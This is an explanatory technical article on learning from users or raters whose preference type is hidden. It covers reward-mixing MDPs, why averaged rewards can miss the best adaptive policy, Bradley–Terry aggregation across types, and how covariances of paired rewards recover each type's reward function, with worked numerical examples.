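# Why averaged rewards can miss the best policy when the type of user or rater is hidden

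## What is the problem of learning from hidden types?

Learning from hidden types is the problem of acting well for people who want different things when the learner cannot see which type of person it is dealing with. For example, some users of a chat assistant want short answers and others want long ones, but few say so, and the assistant has to infer what they want from their reactions. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,000 users of WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT, and classified 49.9% as preferring expansive answers, 36.0% as preferring concise ones and 14.1% as having no clear preference. These percentages are rough because a language model inferred the preferences from past conversations, but an assistant that gave everyone long answers would probably annoy about a third of its users. The conversations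 also contain some evidence of each user's type, since in 26.5% of messages users tried a request again and gave feedback on the previous answer. However, the average conversation lasted only 2.54 turns, which leaves the assistant little time to use that evidence.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical college admissions assistant whose customers come mostly from high-income families. Most of these customers would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on the pooled feedback therefore teaches the assistant to mention the grant less, and poorer students lose information they depend on. The paper calls the unseen influence on feedback "hidden context", a term that covers more than personal taste. For example, one of Anthropic's datasets mixes comparisons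 in which raters judged helpfulness with others in which they judged harmlessness. A model trained on the mixture is not given the standard each rater used, so the standard is also a hidden type.

The formal treatment comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how a learner can choose actions to collect as much reward as possible. A reward is a number that scores the outcome, for instance 1 if the user is satisfied and 0 if not. The state is what the learner can see of the current situation (here, the user's question), and the action is what the learner does next (give a short answer or a long one). A policy is a rule for choosing actions. An episode is one interaction of fixed length with one person, whose type stays the same throughout.

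In an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), the state contains everything that affects future rewards, so a policy that depends only on the state can be optimal. When the user's type is hidden, such a policy can miss information that earlier rewards give about later ones. For example, if a user has just disliked a long answer, another long answer is less likely to please them, even if the next question looks exactly like the last one. The learner may therefore need a history-dependent policy, which chooses actions based on everything seen so far in the episode, including earlier rewards.

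### The reward-mixing decision process

Kwon, Caramanis and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Reward-Mixing MDPs*, isolate the case in which types differ only in what they value. A reward-mixing MDP has these parts:

- a finite set of S states and a finite set of A actions;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a) and a distribution over starting states, both shared by all types;
- M reward functions R₁, …, R_M, where Rₘ(r | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s earns reward r from a person of type m;
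- mixing weights w₁, …, w_M, which give the share of each type in the population and add up to one.

At the start of each episode, one type is drawn at random, with probability wₘ for type m. That type's reward function applies for all H steps of the episode, and the learner is never told which type was drawn. The 2021 paper assumes two equally likely types and rewards of 0 or 1. A sequel by the same group, *Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2022), allows any number of types, unknown weights wₘ and any finite set of reward values.

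The learner's goal is a policy whose value comes close to

V* = max over π of Σₘ wₘ · E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H | type m, policy π],

where π ranges over all history-dependent policies. The same π has to serve every type, because the learner cannot pick a policy by type. It can only pick a policy that behaves differently once different rewards have come in.

How the rewards should change the learner's mind follows from Bayes' rule. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, give the update for a wider class of problems in which the transitions may depend on the type as well. There, the learner multiplies its current probability for each type by the chance that this type would have produced the observed next state and the observed reward. With shared transitions the factor for the next state is the same for all types and cancels, which leaves

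new b(m) = b(m) · Rₘ(r | s, a) / Σₖ b(k) · Rₖ(r | s, a),

where b(m) is the probability the learner assigns to type m. Only rewards carry news about the type.

Suppose the assistant considers two types of user: 58% want long answers and 42% want short ones (roughly the WildChat split without the undecided). An answer satisfies a user with probability 0.8 if it is the length they prefer and 0.3 if it is not. The assistant gives a long answer and the user is dissatisfied. Multiplying each type's share by its probability of dissatisfaction gives 0.58 × 0.2 = 0.116 for the long type and 0.42 × 0.7 = 0.294 for the short type. The probability that this user wants short answers is therefore 0.294 / (0.116 + 0.294), or about 72%, up from 42% before the reaction.

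Over many episodes, a learner may be able to estimate the transitions, the weights and the reward functions. But even if it had all of these exactly right, the type of the person in each new episode would still be unknown at the start.

The simplest version of the problem has no states. *Tractable Optimality in Episodic Latent MABs* (2022) defines it as a latent multi-armed bandit, in which the learner chooses among the same actions H times in a row for a person whose type it cannot see. With two actions, rewards of 0 or 1 and five steps, there are 2⁵ = 32 plans that ignore rewards. A policy that reacts to rewards must specify an action for each of 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 possible reward records, so there are 2³¹ such policies, over two billion. This number grows doubly exponentially with the length of the episode, which makes it impractical to try policies one by one.

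### Where the formal problem came from

The problem grew out of multi-task reinforcement learning, in which a learner faces a series of related tasks and tries to reuse what it learned from earlier ones. Brunskill and Li (2013), in *Sample Complexity of Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, studied tasks drawn at random from a finite set of MDPs, where the learner does not know which MDP each new task is. Their examples were a tutoring system with honors, standard and remedial students, a marketing system with a few kinds of customer, and patients whose best treatment depends on an unseen feature of their physiology. Their algorithm explores a first batch of tasks one at a time and groups those that look alike. It then tries to match each later task to one of the groups, which is usually faster than learning the task from scratch.

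Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, had in mind websites that adapt to visitors without profiles by inferring their age or gender from the pages they visit. They too proposed to cluster past interactions, explore a little with each new visitor, classify the visitor and then exploit the classification. They measured success against an agent that has the right policy for each visitor from the first click, and acknowledged that the shortfall must then grow in proportion to the number of visitors, since some reward is lost while classifying each one. V* is a fairer benchmark because it is the most that any policy can earn without knowing the type in advance. They also mention a 2014 bandit paper by Maillard and Mannor in which, as in reward mixing, only the rewards depend on the hidden variable.

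Clustering needs long interactions. Kwon and colleagues point out in *RL for Latent MDPs* that earlier guarantees assume the learner can visit every combination of state and action several times within a single episode, so the episode length H must be at least on the order of S × A. A web session or a course of treatment is usually much shorter. The paper uses the name latent MDP for a problem previously called hidden-model MDP, multitask reinforcement learning, contextual MDP, multi-modal MDP and concurrent MDP. It also shows that in the general case, where both transitions and rewards may differ by type, the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the number of types.

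The reward-mixing MDP followed later in 2021 as a restricted class of latent MDPs. For two types, Kwon and colleagues gave the first polynomial-time algorithm that makes no further assumptions about the dynamics. *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (2024) returns to general latent MDPs, with a constant number of types. The objective is still to find the best history-dependent policy.

### Rewards during an episode, comparisons beforehand

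Evidence about what people value comes mainly as numerical scores or as comparisons. In the theory above, the learner sees a number after each action. Developers of language models more often start from comparisons collected beforehand, in which a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these choices to fit a reward model, which estimates the rewards behind them, and then trains the language model to score well on it.

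The usual link from choices to rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and which Ernst Zermelo had already studied in the 1920s. Write rₘ(a) for the reward that type m attaches to answer a. The chance that a rater of type m prefers a to b is then

P(a over b | m) = exp(rₘ(a)) / [exp(rₘ(a)) + exp(rₘ(b))] = σ(rₘ(a) − rₘ(b)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a coin flip, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%. Only the difference enters, so adding the same constant to all of a type's rewards changes no prediction. Comparisons can therefore settle a reward function at best up to that constant.

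For a mixed population, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, average the choice probabilities over types, which gives Σₘ wₘ σ(rₘ(a) − rₘ(b)). Because the logistic curve σ flattens large reward differences before they are averaged, the result generally differs from applying σ to the difference in averaged reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an ordinary least-squares fit to numerical ratings avoids this problem and converges to the averaged reward even when the type is hidden, whereas a Bradley–Terry fit to pooled comparisons ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule.

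The two forms of feedback also differ in what the learner knows about their source. The learner knows that all the rewards in one episode come from one person, but a comparison in a pooled dataset is typically anonymous and can't be linked to other answers by the same rater. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) treats anonymous and repeated answers as separate channels of information. In the anonymous channel, every answer comes from a freshly drawn type, while in the repeat channel the same type answers again. The analyst learns nothing about the rater except that the two labels share a source. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) observes that a platform may have a very large number of comparisons and still struggle to get several from any one user.

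### Identifiability and the three targets

A quantity is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it uniquely. If it is not identifiable, more data of the same kind cannot settle its value. For a model's parameters, identifiability means that any two different settings must produce different distributions of observations (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2008, *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*).

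In a model with hidden types, the names of the types are arbitrary. Swapping "type 1" and "type 2" has no effect on the data, so the model can be identified only up to relabeling. A model may also be identifiable except at a set of parameter values with measure zero, which a random draw of the parameters would almost surely miss. Statisticians call this generic identifiability, and Allman and colleagues argue that it is generally enough for data analysis.

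Comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns doesn't reliably show whether data can determine a model's parameters. A model with three types of people who each answer four yes-or-no questions has 14 parameters, made up of twelve answer probabilities and two free weights for the types. The four answers have 16 possible patterns, which give 15 independent frequencies to fit, more than the number of parameters. But the distributions the model can produce fill only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many parameter settings fit the same data.

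What a learner needs to identify depends on what it is after. Shirali and colleagues give a small example with three equally common types of reader, who attach these rewards to summaries of different lengths:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Averaged reward | 4/3 | 1 | 4/3 |

A learner could try to learn any of three things. The first is each type's reward function, shown in the first three rows. The second is the averaged reward, shown in the bottom row, which weights each type by how common it is. The third is the best policy, a rule for choosing which summary to offer first and what to offer next given the response.

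*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether data are enough to determine a target: any two reward functions that would generate the same data must also give the same target. The paper states the test for a single reward function, but it also works with the whole mixture of reward functions, including the weights, in place of the single one. Suppose raters choose anonymously between short and long summaries. Type A picks the long one 98% of the time, type B 2% and type C 50%, so with equal numbers of each type, the average is one half. A population indifferent to length would produce the same frequencies, so these data fail the test when the target is the types' reward functions.

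Learning one target does not guarantee learning another. The first three rows of the table do not determine the fourth, because the average also depends on the share of readers in each type. If half the readers were of type A and a quarter each of types B and C, the averaged rewards would be 1, 1 and 2, and short and long would no longer tie. A learner can also find a good policy without knowing the rows. Skalse and colleagues note that many reward functions can share the same optimal policies, in which case the learner need not be able to distinguish them from the data. In reward-mixing MDPs, some combinations of states and actions can never occur in the same episode, so their joint rewards stay unknown and the types may be impossible to recover. Kwon and colleagues proved in 2022 that a learner can still find a near-optimal policy.

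Shirali and colleagues hold that the averaged reward is the natural thing to maximize for a mixed population. Kwon and colleagues, in their first reward-mixing paper, write that the averaged reward is not sufficient to obtain the optimal policy. These claims may appear to conflict because they concern different kinds of policy. Shirali's policy picks a response to a query without seeing any reward first, while Kwon's has H steps in which to react to the rewards it receives.

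## When is the averaged reward enough, and when does it give the wrong policy?

The averaged reward is enough to choose a policy whenever nothing the learner sees during an episode depends on the person's type. This holds for a chat assistant that gives a single answer, and for one that learns how satisfied a user was only after the conversation ends. Either assistant can treat the population as one imaginary person whose rewards are the population averages, and the best policy for that person is also the best available policy for the real population. This stops being true when the learner can react to rewards during the episode.

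### Why averaging works for a policy that ignores rewards

Write rₘ(s, a) for the expected reward of action a in state s for a person of type m, and r̄(s, a) = Σₘ wₘ rₘ(s, a) for the averaged reward. Consider a policy that looks at states but not at rewards. In a reward-mixing MDP the transitions are the same for all types, so this policy passes through the same states and actions with the same probabilities whoever the person is. Let dₜ(s, a) be the probability that it takes action a in state s at step t. Its value is

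Σₘ wₘ Σₜ Σₛ,ₐ dₜ(s, a) rₘ(s, a) = Σₜ Σₛ,ₐ dₜ(s, a) Σₘ wₘ rₘ(s, a) = Σₜ Σₛ,ₐ dₜ(s, a) r̄(s, a).

The middle step changes the order of the sums, which is valid because dₜ(s, a) does not depend on m. The right-hand side is the value of the same policy in an ordinary MDP with reward r̄. Since every policy that ignores rewards has the same value in both problems, the best such policy is also the same.

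Ramachandran and Amir proved this in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) for a learner that watches an expert and infers a probability distribution over the expert's possible reward functions. They showed that the optimal policy for the mean reward function minimizes the expected loss. The proof again uses linearity. Under a fixed policy, the value of a state is a weighted sum of rewards, so its expected value is the same weighted sum of expected rewards. Their policies map states to actions and never react to a reward. Chajewska, Koller and Parr, in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (2000), had already called it well known that a planner who is unsure of someone's utilities can use the mean utilities.

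The mean has to reflect the information the learner has when it makes the decision. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which a robot makes office supplies for a person who values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. The robot starts with the assumption that θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. It can make 90 of one item or 50 of each. With the initial mean of one half, 50 of each is best and is worth 50. Now suppose the person goes first and makes two staples if θ is below a third, two paperclips if it is above two thirds, and one of each in between. If the person makes two staples, the mean of θ falls to one sixth, and 90 staples are worth 90 × 5/6 = 75. Over the three equally likely demonstrations, the robot's expected reward is (75 + 50 + 75) / 3, or about 67. The robot maximizes a mean reward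 in every case, but the mean it should use depends on which demonstration it saw.

In a reward-mixing MDP, the evidence arrives while the learner is still acting. If the policy reacts to rewards, it will behave differently with different types, so dₜ(s, a) becomes dₜ(s, a | m) and the sum over types can no longer move past it. The value is then

Σₜ Σₛ,ₐ [ d̄ₜ(s, a) r̄(s, a) + Covₘ(dₜ(s, a | m), rₘ(s, a)) ],

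where d̄ₜ(s, a) is the average of dₜ(s, a | m) over types. The covariance is the average over types of the product of the two quantities, minus the product of their averages. It is positive if the people who like an action get it more often than the people who don't. The averaged rewards determine the first term for any given set of action frequencies, but they contain no information about the second.

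*Tractable Optimality in Episodic Latent MABs* makes the same distinction between one-step and longer episodes. A standard bandit algorithm that tracks each action's mean reward is optimal when each episode has one step. The paper explains that the means are not enough with more steps, because earlier rewards are correlated with later ones.

### Three worlds with the same averages

A small example shows how much can go wrong. An episode has two steps, and at each step the learner chooses a, b or c. Action c always pays 0.6. Actions a and b pay either 1 or 0, and each averages 0.5 over a population with two equally common types. At least three different worlds fit this description:

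- **World X:** one type rewards only a, and the other rewards only b.
- **World Y:** the types behave alike, and every use of a or b is a fresh toss of a fair coin.
- **World Z:** one type rewards both a and b, and the other rewards neither.

A planner that sees only the averages will play c twice in all three worlds and earn 1.2.

In world X, the learner should try a first. It starts with 50% belief in each type. If a succeeds, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the type that likes a to 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1, so the learner should play a again. If a fails, the type that likes b has probability 1, and the learner should switch to b. The second step gives a reward of 1 either way, so the expected total is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, which is 0.3 more than always playing c gives.

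In world Y, action a succeeds with probability 0.5 for both types. The belief after a success is 0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, the same as before, and a failure leaves it unchanged too. Trying a therefore lowers the expected reward by 0.1 and gives the learner no information about the type. The best policy is to choose c twice, with a value of 1.2 and no loss.

In world Z, if a succeeds, the user is the type that likes both actions, so the learner should play a again for a sure reward of 1. If a fails, the user is the type that likes neither, and b would fail too, so the learner should switch to c. The expected total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.3, which is 0.1 more than always playing c.

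Using the best policy of one world in another can be worse than playing safe:

| Policy | World X | World Y | World Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try a; repeat it after a success, switch to b after a failure | **1.5** | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Play c twice | 1.2 | **1.2** | 1.2 |
| Try a; repeat it after a success, fall back on c after a failure | 1.3 | 1.05 | **1.3** |

No row is best in every column. A method that receives only the averages gets the same input in all three worlds, so it must make the same choice in all of them and be wrong in at least one. More data of the same kind would not help, because the averages here are already exact.

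What separates the worlds is the covariance between the reward from a and the reward from b when both come from the same person. The average product of the two rewards is 0 in world X, 0.25 in world Y and 0.5 in world Z. Subtracting 0.5 × 0.5 gives covariances of −0.25, 0 and +0.25. Write κ for this covariance. After a has failed, the expected reward from b is

(0.5 − (0.25 + κ)) / 0.5 = 0.5 − 2κ,

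which comes to 1, 0.5 and 0 in the three worlds. Switching to b after a failure therefore beats c only if κ is below −0.05. To estimate κ, the learner needs pairs of rewards from the same episode.

A learner that cannot get such pairs still has to choose a policy. In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, Wang and Boutilier use a rule for decisions when someone's utilities are not fully known. The rule picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best is smallest. Playing c twice can fall 0.3 short, in world X. The policy in the last row of the table never falls more than 0.2 short, and no deterministic policy has a smaller worst-case shortfall. So even a cautious learner that thinks it could be in any of the three worlds has a reason to try a.

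### What a trial is worth

Trying a gives up 0.1 at the first step in exchange for a better choice at the second. The usual measure of such a benefit is the value of information, which is the expected value of the best decision after seeing the answer, minus the value of the best decision without it. Chajewska and colleagues trace this measure to a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard.

Without any evidence, the learner can get at most 0.6 at the second step. If it has seen the result of a, the second step is worth 1 in world X, 0.6 in world Y and 0.8 in world Z, so the information is worth 0.4, 0 and 0.2 respectively. After subtracting the 0.1 lost by running the trial, the net gain is 0.3 in world X, −0.1 in world Y and 0.1 in world Z.

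Chajewska and colleagues considered medical decisions such as prenatal diagnosis, where doctors recommended testing all women over 35, based on a single "universal" utility function. They found that the best choice depended considerably on how a woman felt about the risk of miscarriage and of having a child with Down's syndrome. Their algorithm starts with the distribution of utilities among similar patients and finds the best strategy for the mean. It then asks the patient the question with the highest value of information, updates the distribution and repeats until the expected loss from stopping is small enough. These questions are separate from the treatment, whereas an action in a reward-mixing MDP serves as both, so the learner may have to give up some reward to get information.

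Types often differ less sharply than in world X, and then the averages may give the right policy. Suppose one type likes a 80% of the time and b 20% of the time, and the other type is the reverse. If a succeeds, the learner is 80% sure of the first type, and playing a again has an expected reward of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. By symmetry, playing b after a fails has the same expected reward. Trying a first therefore earns 0.5 + 0.68 = 1.18 on average, slightly less than the 1.2 from playing c twice. The first reward gives some information about the type, but using it gains only 0.08 over c in the second round, which is less than the 0.1 lost by trying a in the first.

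With a third step, starting with a is worthwhile, because the learner can use the first result twice and the second step brings more evidence. The best policy starts with a and follows the evidence, playing c last if the first two results point to different types. It earns about 1.89, compared with 1.8 for playing c three times. Whether the averaged reward is enough therefore depends on the episode length as well as the population.

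A learner that looks only one question ahead can miss such opportunities. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, points out that if no single answer can change the decision, a one-step calculation values every question at zero, so the learner never asks. This happens in the last example if the reward of c is raised to 0.7. One success increases the expected reward of a only to 0.68, still below 0.7, so a one-step calculation finds no benefit in trying a. Two successes in a row would increase a's expected reward to 0.76. In a long enough episode the trials are worthwhile, because a learner that knew the type could earn 0.8 per step.

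Boutilier therefore treats the whole series of questions as one partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the learner cannot see the full state. The hidden part is the user's utility function, which never changes. A reward-mixing MDP is the same kind of POMDP, with the type as the hidden part.

### Why the belief can replace the history

The optimal policy may depend on the history of the episode, but it needs only a summary of that history. Given the person's type and the current state, earlier rewards have no further bearing on what comes next. If the learner's current belief is b(m), any plan for the remaining steps is therefore worth

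Σₘ b(m) × (value of the plan from state s for type m).

If two histories end in the same state with the same belief and the same number of steps left, every plan has the same value after both. The same plan can then be best after both, so the learner loses nothing by forgetting which history occurred. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a similar result for a robot that works with a person whose reward function it does not know. Some optimal pair of policies for the two depends only on the current state and the robot's belief.

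The value of acting optimally from step t onward follows the recursion

Vₜ(s, b) = maxₐ { Σₘ b(m) rₘ(s, a) + E[Vₜ₊₁(s′, b′)] },

where s′ is the next state and b′ is the belief after the Bayes update. The first term is an averaged reward, but with the current belief in place of the population weights wₘ. *A Direct Approach for Handling Contextual Bandits with Latent State Dynamics* (2026) derives the same kind of average for problems in which the hidden state changes over time. The second term includes the value of information, because b′ depends on the action and on the reward it brings.

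A learner needs both terms. Suppose it updates its belief perfectly but always takes the action with the highest immediate expected reward. In world X it starts with c, which gives a reward of 0.6 for everyone and so reveals nothing about the type. Its belief stays at 50%, so it plays c again. Its total reward is 1.2, the same as for a learner that never updates.

The recursion also shows why information cannot hurt a learner that uses it optimally. The value of each plan is a linear function of the belief, and the learner takes the maximum over plans, so V is convex. The learner's expected belief after seeing a reward equals its current belief. Because V is convex, its average over the possible later beliefs is at least as high as its value at the current belief. In the last step of world X, the value is the largest of q, 1 − q and 0.6, where q is the probability of the type that likes a.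 This value is 0.6 at q = 0.5 and 1 at q = 0 or q = 1, which gives the difference of 0.4 calculated above.

A hidden user type makes planning harder than in an ordinary MDP. Boutilier and Poole, in *Computing Optimal Policies for Partially Observable Decision Processes using Compact Representations*, note that belief-based methods can construct optimal policies without explicitly considering past history, but require a lot of computation. For latent bandits with M types, *Tractable Optimality in Episodic Latent MABs* cites a standard planning algorithm whose running time includes the factor (H²/ε)^O(M), where ε is the tolerated error. The exponent grows with the number of types. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes intractable planning under uncertainty as one obstacle to building assistants that treat the user's goal as unknown.

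Some methods use only a short summary of the history. *Adaptive Exploration for Latent-State Bandits* (2026) gives an ordinary bandit algorithm the previous action and its reward as extra context, on the grounds that they carry information about a slowly changing hidden state. In the two-step worlds, this context would be the entire history, so nothing would be lost. In longer episodes with a fixed type, it omits older evidence. Kwon and colleagues (2022) constructed an extreme case in which the best last action depends on whether the number of earlier zero rewards is even or odd. With three or more steps, the latest reward alone carries no information about which it is.

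### Is the average still the right goal for a population?

One could argue that because a single policy has to serve everyone, the average over people is the right thing to maximize, whatever the covariances. Shirali and colleagues make the best case for this view. Their policy responds only once, so the linearity proof applies. They also subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, but this penalty is the same for every type, so it does not affect the argument.

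Their Proposition 3.1 concerns which ways of combining the types' rewards into one score are well defined when the evidence consists of comparisons. Comparisons determine each type's rewards only up to an added constant, so adding 10 to all of one type's rewards should not change the ranking of responses. Ranking responses by their worst-off type fails this test. In the earlier table of summary lengths, the lowest rewards for short, medium and long summaries are 0, 1 and 0, so medium wins. Adding 10 to every reward of types A and C changes no comparison, but it makes type B the worst off for every length, with rewards of 4, 1 and 0, so short wins. Averaging passes the test because every response's average rises by the same amount, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

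Shirali and colleagues conclude that the combined score must be affine, meaning a weighted sum of the types' rewards plus a constant. An increasing function of a weighted sum, such as its exponential, would also pass the test, but it ranks the responses the same way. The result rules out the worst-off rule and Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities. It does not determine the weights. Shirali and colleagues prefer to count people equally and write that other weights would need strong justification. But they call the choice of aggregation "inherently a social and policy question" and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

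Even equal weights require a judgment about how one person's rewards compare with another's. In the Bradley–Terry model, the unit of reward depends on how consistently someone chooses, so a type that answers more consistently has larger reward differences and more influence on the average. Boutilier notes in a footnote that taking an expectation over utility functions makes sense only under certain "calibration assumptions". If the feedback is scores with a meaningful zero, such as 1 for a satisfied user and 0 for a dissatisfied one, the argument from arbitrary constants no longer applies, and the worst-off rule is an option again.

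This does not justify planning with averaged rewards in a longer interaction. The objective V* also uses the population weights, but it averages what each type receives from the policy, whereas the shortcut averages the rewards before choosing the policy. "Try a, then switch to b if it fails" is also a single policy for everyone, since the learner applies the same rule to each person. Shirali and colleagues' result covers such a conversation only if the policy gets no evidence about the type before it answers. If the query includes the user's earlier reactions, the weights should be the current belief about the user's type instead of the population shares.

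The value judgment does matter for adaptive policies, because they can help some types at the expense of others. In world X, the best policy gives 2 to people who like a, but it gives 1 to people who like b, less than the 1.2 they would get from playing c twice. The learner can fix this by tossing a coin to decide whether to start with a or b, which gives both types 1.5 on average. No such fix exists in world Z, where people who like both actions receive 2 but those who like neither receive 0.6, half of what they would get from playing c twice. Someone who cares most about the worst-off type would play c twice there, even if they knew both reward functions perfectly.

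## What do pairs of rewards from the same episode reveal?

When there are two equally common types, pairs of rewards from the same episode are enough to find a near-optimal policy, and they often also reveal what each type values. The three worlds above had the same average rewards and differed only in κ, the covariance between the rewards from a and b. Kwon and colleagues based their 2021 algorithm on such covariances.

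### From covariances to reward functions

Call an action taken in a particular state a choice, and write x, y or z for it. (The usual term is "state-action pair", which becomes confusing once these pairs come in pairs.) Rewards are 0 or 1, and p₁(x) and p₂(x) are the probabilities that choice x earns a reward of 1 from a person of type 1 or type 2. Define

p₊(x) = ½[p₁(x) + p₂(x)] and p₋(x) = ½[p₁(x) − p₂(x)].

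Here p₊ is the averaged reward and p₋ is half the difference between the two types' mean rewards, so p₁ = p₊ + p₋ and p₂ = p₊ − p₋. A learner can estimate p₊ from single rewards but not p₋, because it never finds out which type gave which reward.

Now let μ(x, y) be the average product of the rewards from x and y when the same person gives both. For a person of known type the two rewards are independent, so

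μ(x, y) = ½[p₁(x)p₁(y) + p₂(x)p₂(y)].

Writing p₁ and p₂ in terms of p₊ and p₋ turns this into

½[(p₊(x) + p₋(x))(p₊(y) + p₋(y)) + (p₊(x) − p₋(x))(p₊(y) − p₋(y))].

Mixed terms such as p₊(x)p₋(y) appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. What remains is

μ(x, y) − p₊(x)p₊(y) = p₋(x)p₋(y).

The learner can find the product of the two half-differences on the right side by measuring the covariance on the left. In world X, the half-differences are 0.5 for a and −0.5 for b, so their product is −0.25, the κ found earlier.

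Suppose a chat assistant can give a long answer, a short answer or a worked example, and that these satisfy the two types of user with the following probabilities:

| Choice | Type 1 | Type 2 | p₊ | p₋ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Short answer | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Worked example | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

A user who receives both a long and a short answer likes both with probability ½(0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.13. Subtracting 0.5 × 0.5 gives −0.12, which is 0.3 × (−0.4). The same calculation for every two choices fills a matrix:

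| | Long | Short | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.09 | −0.12 | 0.06 |
| Short | −0.12 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Example | 0.06 | −0.08 | 0.04 |

Each row is a multiple of every other row (the second is −4/3 times the first), so the matrix has rank one. It equals qqᵀ, where q is the column of half-differences (0.3, −0.4, 0.2). Its only nonzero eigenvalue is 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.29, and the matching eigenvector is parallel to q. Scaling that eigenvector to length √0.29 therefore gives q, up to its sign. Adding q to the averages gives one type's reward function, and subtracting it gives the other's.

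The derivation assumes that the people behind each recorded pair are split evenly between the two types. This fails if the learner chooses what to try next based on the reward it just received. Suppose it tries b only after a has failed. Every product it records is then 0, so it calculates κ = 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, which points to world X even though it might be in world Z, where people who dislike a also dislike b. The algorithm of Kwon and colleagues avoids this problem because its exploration rule does not depend on the rewards of the current episode.

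### When no choice occurs twice

The diagonal of the matrix (0.09, 0.16 and 0.04) is harder to measure than the rest. To estimate μ(x, x), the learner needs two separate rewards for the same choice from the same person. Using one reward twice gives the wrong value because a reward of 0 or 1 equals its own square. For the long answer, the learner would get 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 instead of 0.09. The 0.25 is the whole variance of a single reward, including the randomness that remains once the type is known.

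In a bandit problem, the learner can repeat an action. In some other problems, no state comes up twice in an episode, so the learner gets no samples of the diagonal, as Kwon and colleagues point out in their 2022 sequel. A conversation is one such problem if the state includes everything said so far.

Three choices can replace the missing diagonal entry. For any x, y and z about which the types differ,

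p₋(x)² = [p₋(x)p₋(y)] × [p₋(x)p₋(z)] / [p₋(y)p₋(z)],

since p₋(y) and p₋(z) cancel. In the example this gives (−0.12 × 0.06) / (−0.08) = 0.09, and the square root returns 0.3 for the long answer. Dividing the other products by 0.3 gives −0.12 / 0.3 = −0.4 for the short answer and 0.06 / 0.3 = 0.2 for the worked example.

Each user needs to receive only two of the three responses. Some can receive a long and a short answer, others a long answer and an example, and others a short answer and an example. This is useful if conversations are as short as those in WildChat.

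The formula works only if the types differ on all three choices, though. If they felt the same about worked examples, two of the three products would be zero and the formula would give 0/0. The learner would then know only that the half-differences for long and short answers multiply to −0.12, which fits 0.3 and −0.4 but also 0.4 and −0.3, or 0.24 and −0.5. As long as neither choice can occur twice in an episode, all of these values give the same probability to every possible record of rewards, so the same policies are best under all of them.

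Small half-differences make the formula sensitive to errors. For example, half-differences of 0.4, 0.05 and 0.05 have pairwise products of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.0025. If the learner estimates the last product as 0.003, it gets 0.365 instead of 0.4 for the first choice, and 0.055 instead of 0.05 for the other two. Kwon and colleagues prove a general version of this in the 2021 paper. Their error bound for the largest of the three half-differences is looser than the bounds for the other two by the ratio of the largest to the second largest, which is eight here. They also show that the larger error does limited damage, because it arises when the other choices in the episode separate the types only weakly, and then the learner never becomes sure enough of the type for the error to matter much.

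### Which type is which

A square root can be positive or negative, so the half-difference for the long answer could also be −0.3. Given the products, the other two must then be 0.4 and −0.2. This swaps the two columns of probabilities in the table. When the types are equally common, the swap only relabels them, so the learner can pick either version.

If the types are not equally common, the sign matters. Let w be the share of type 1, let p₊ = wp₁ + (1 − w)p₂ be the averaged reward, and let d = p₁ − p₂ be the full difference. Kwon and colleagues show that the covariance becomes

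μ(x, y) − p₊(x)p₊(y) = w(1 − w) d(x)d(y).

The matrix still has rank one, so the learner can find the sizes of the differences as before. But the reward functions are now p₁ = p₊ + (1 − w)d and p₂ = p₊ − wd, which are no longer mirror images. Suppose that 80% of users are of type 1, long answers satisfy half of all users, and d is either 0.4 or −0.4. If d is 0.4, long answers satisfy 58% of type 1 users and 18% of type 2 users; if d is −0.4, the figures are 42% and 82%. The averages and all pairwise products are the same in both cases, but renaming the types cannot turn one case into the other.

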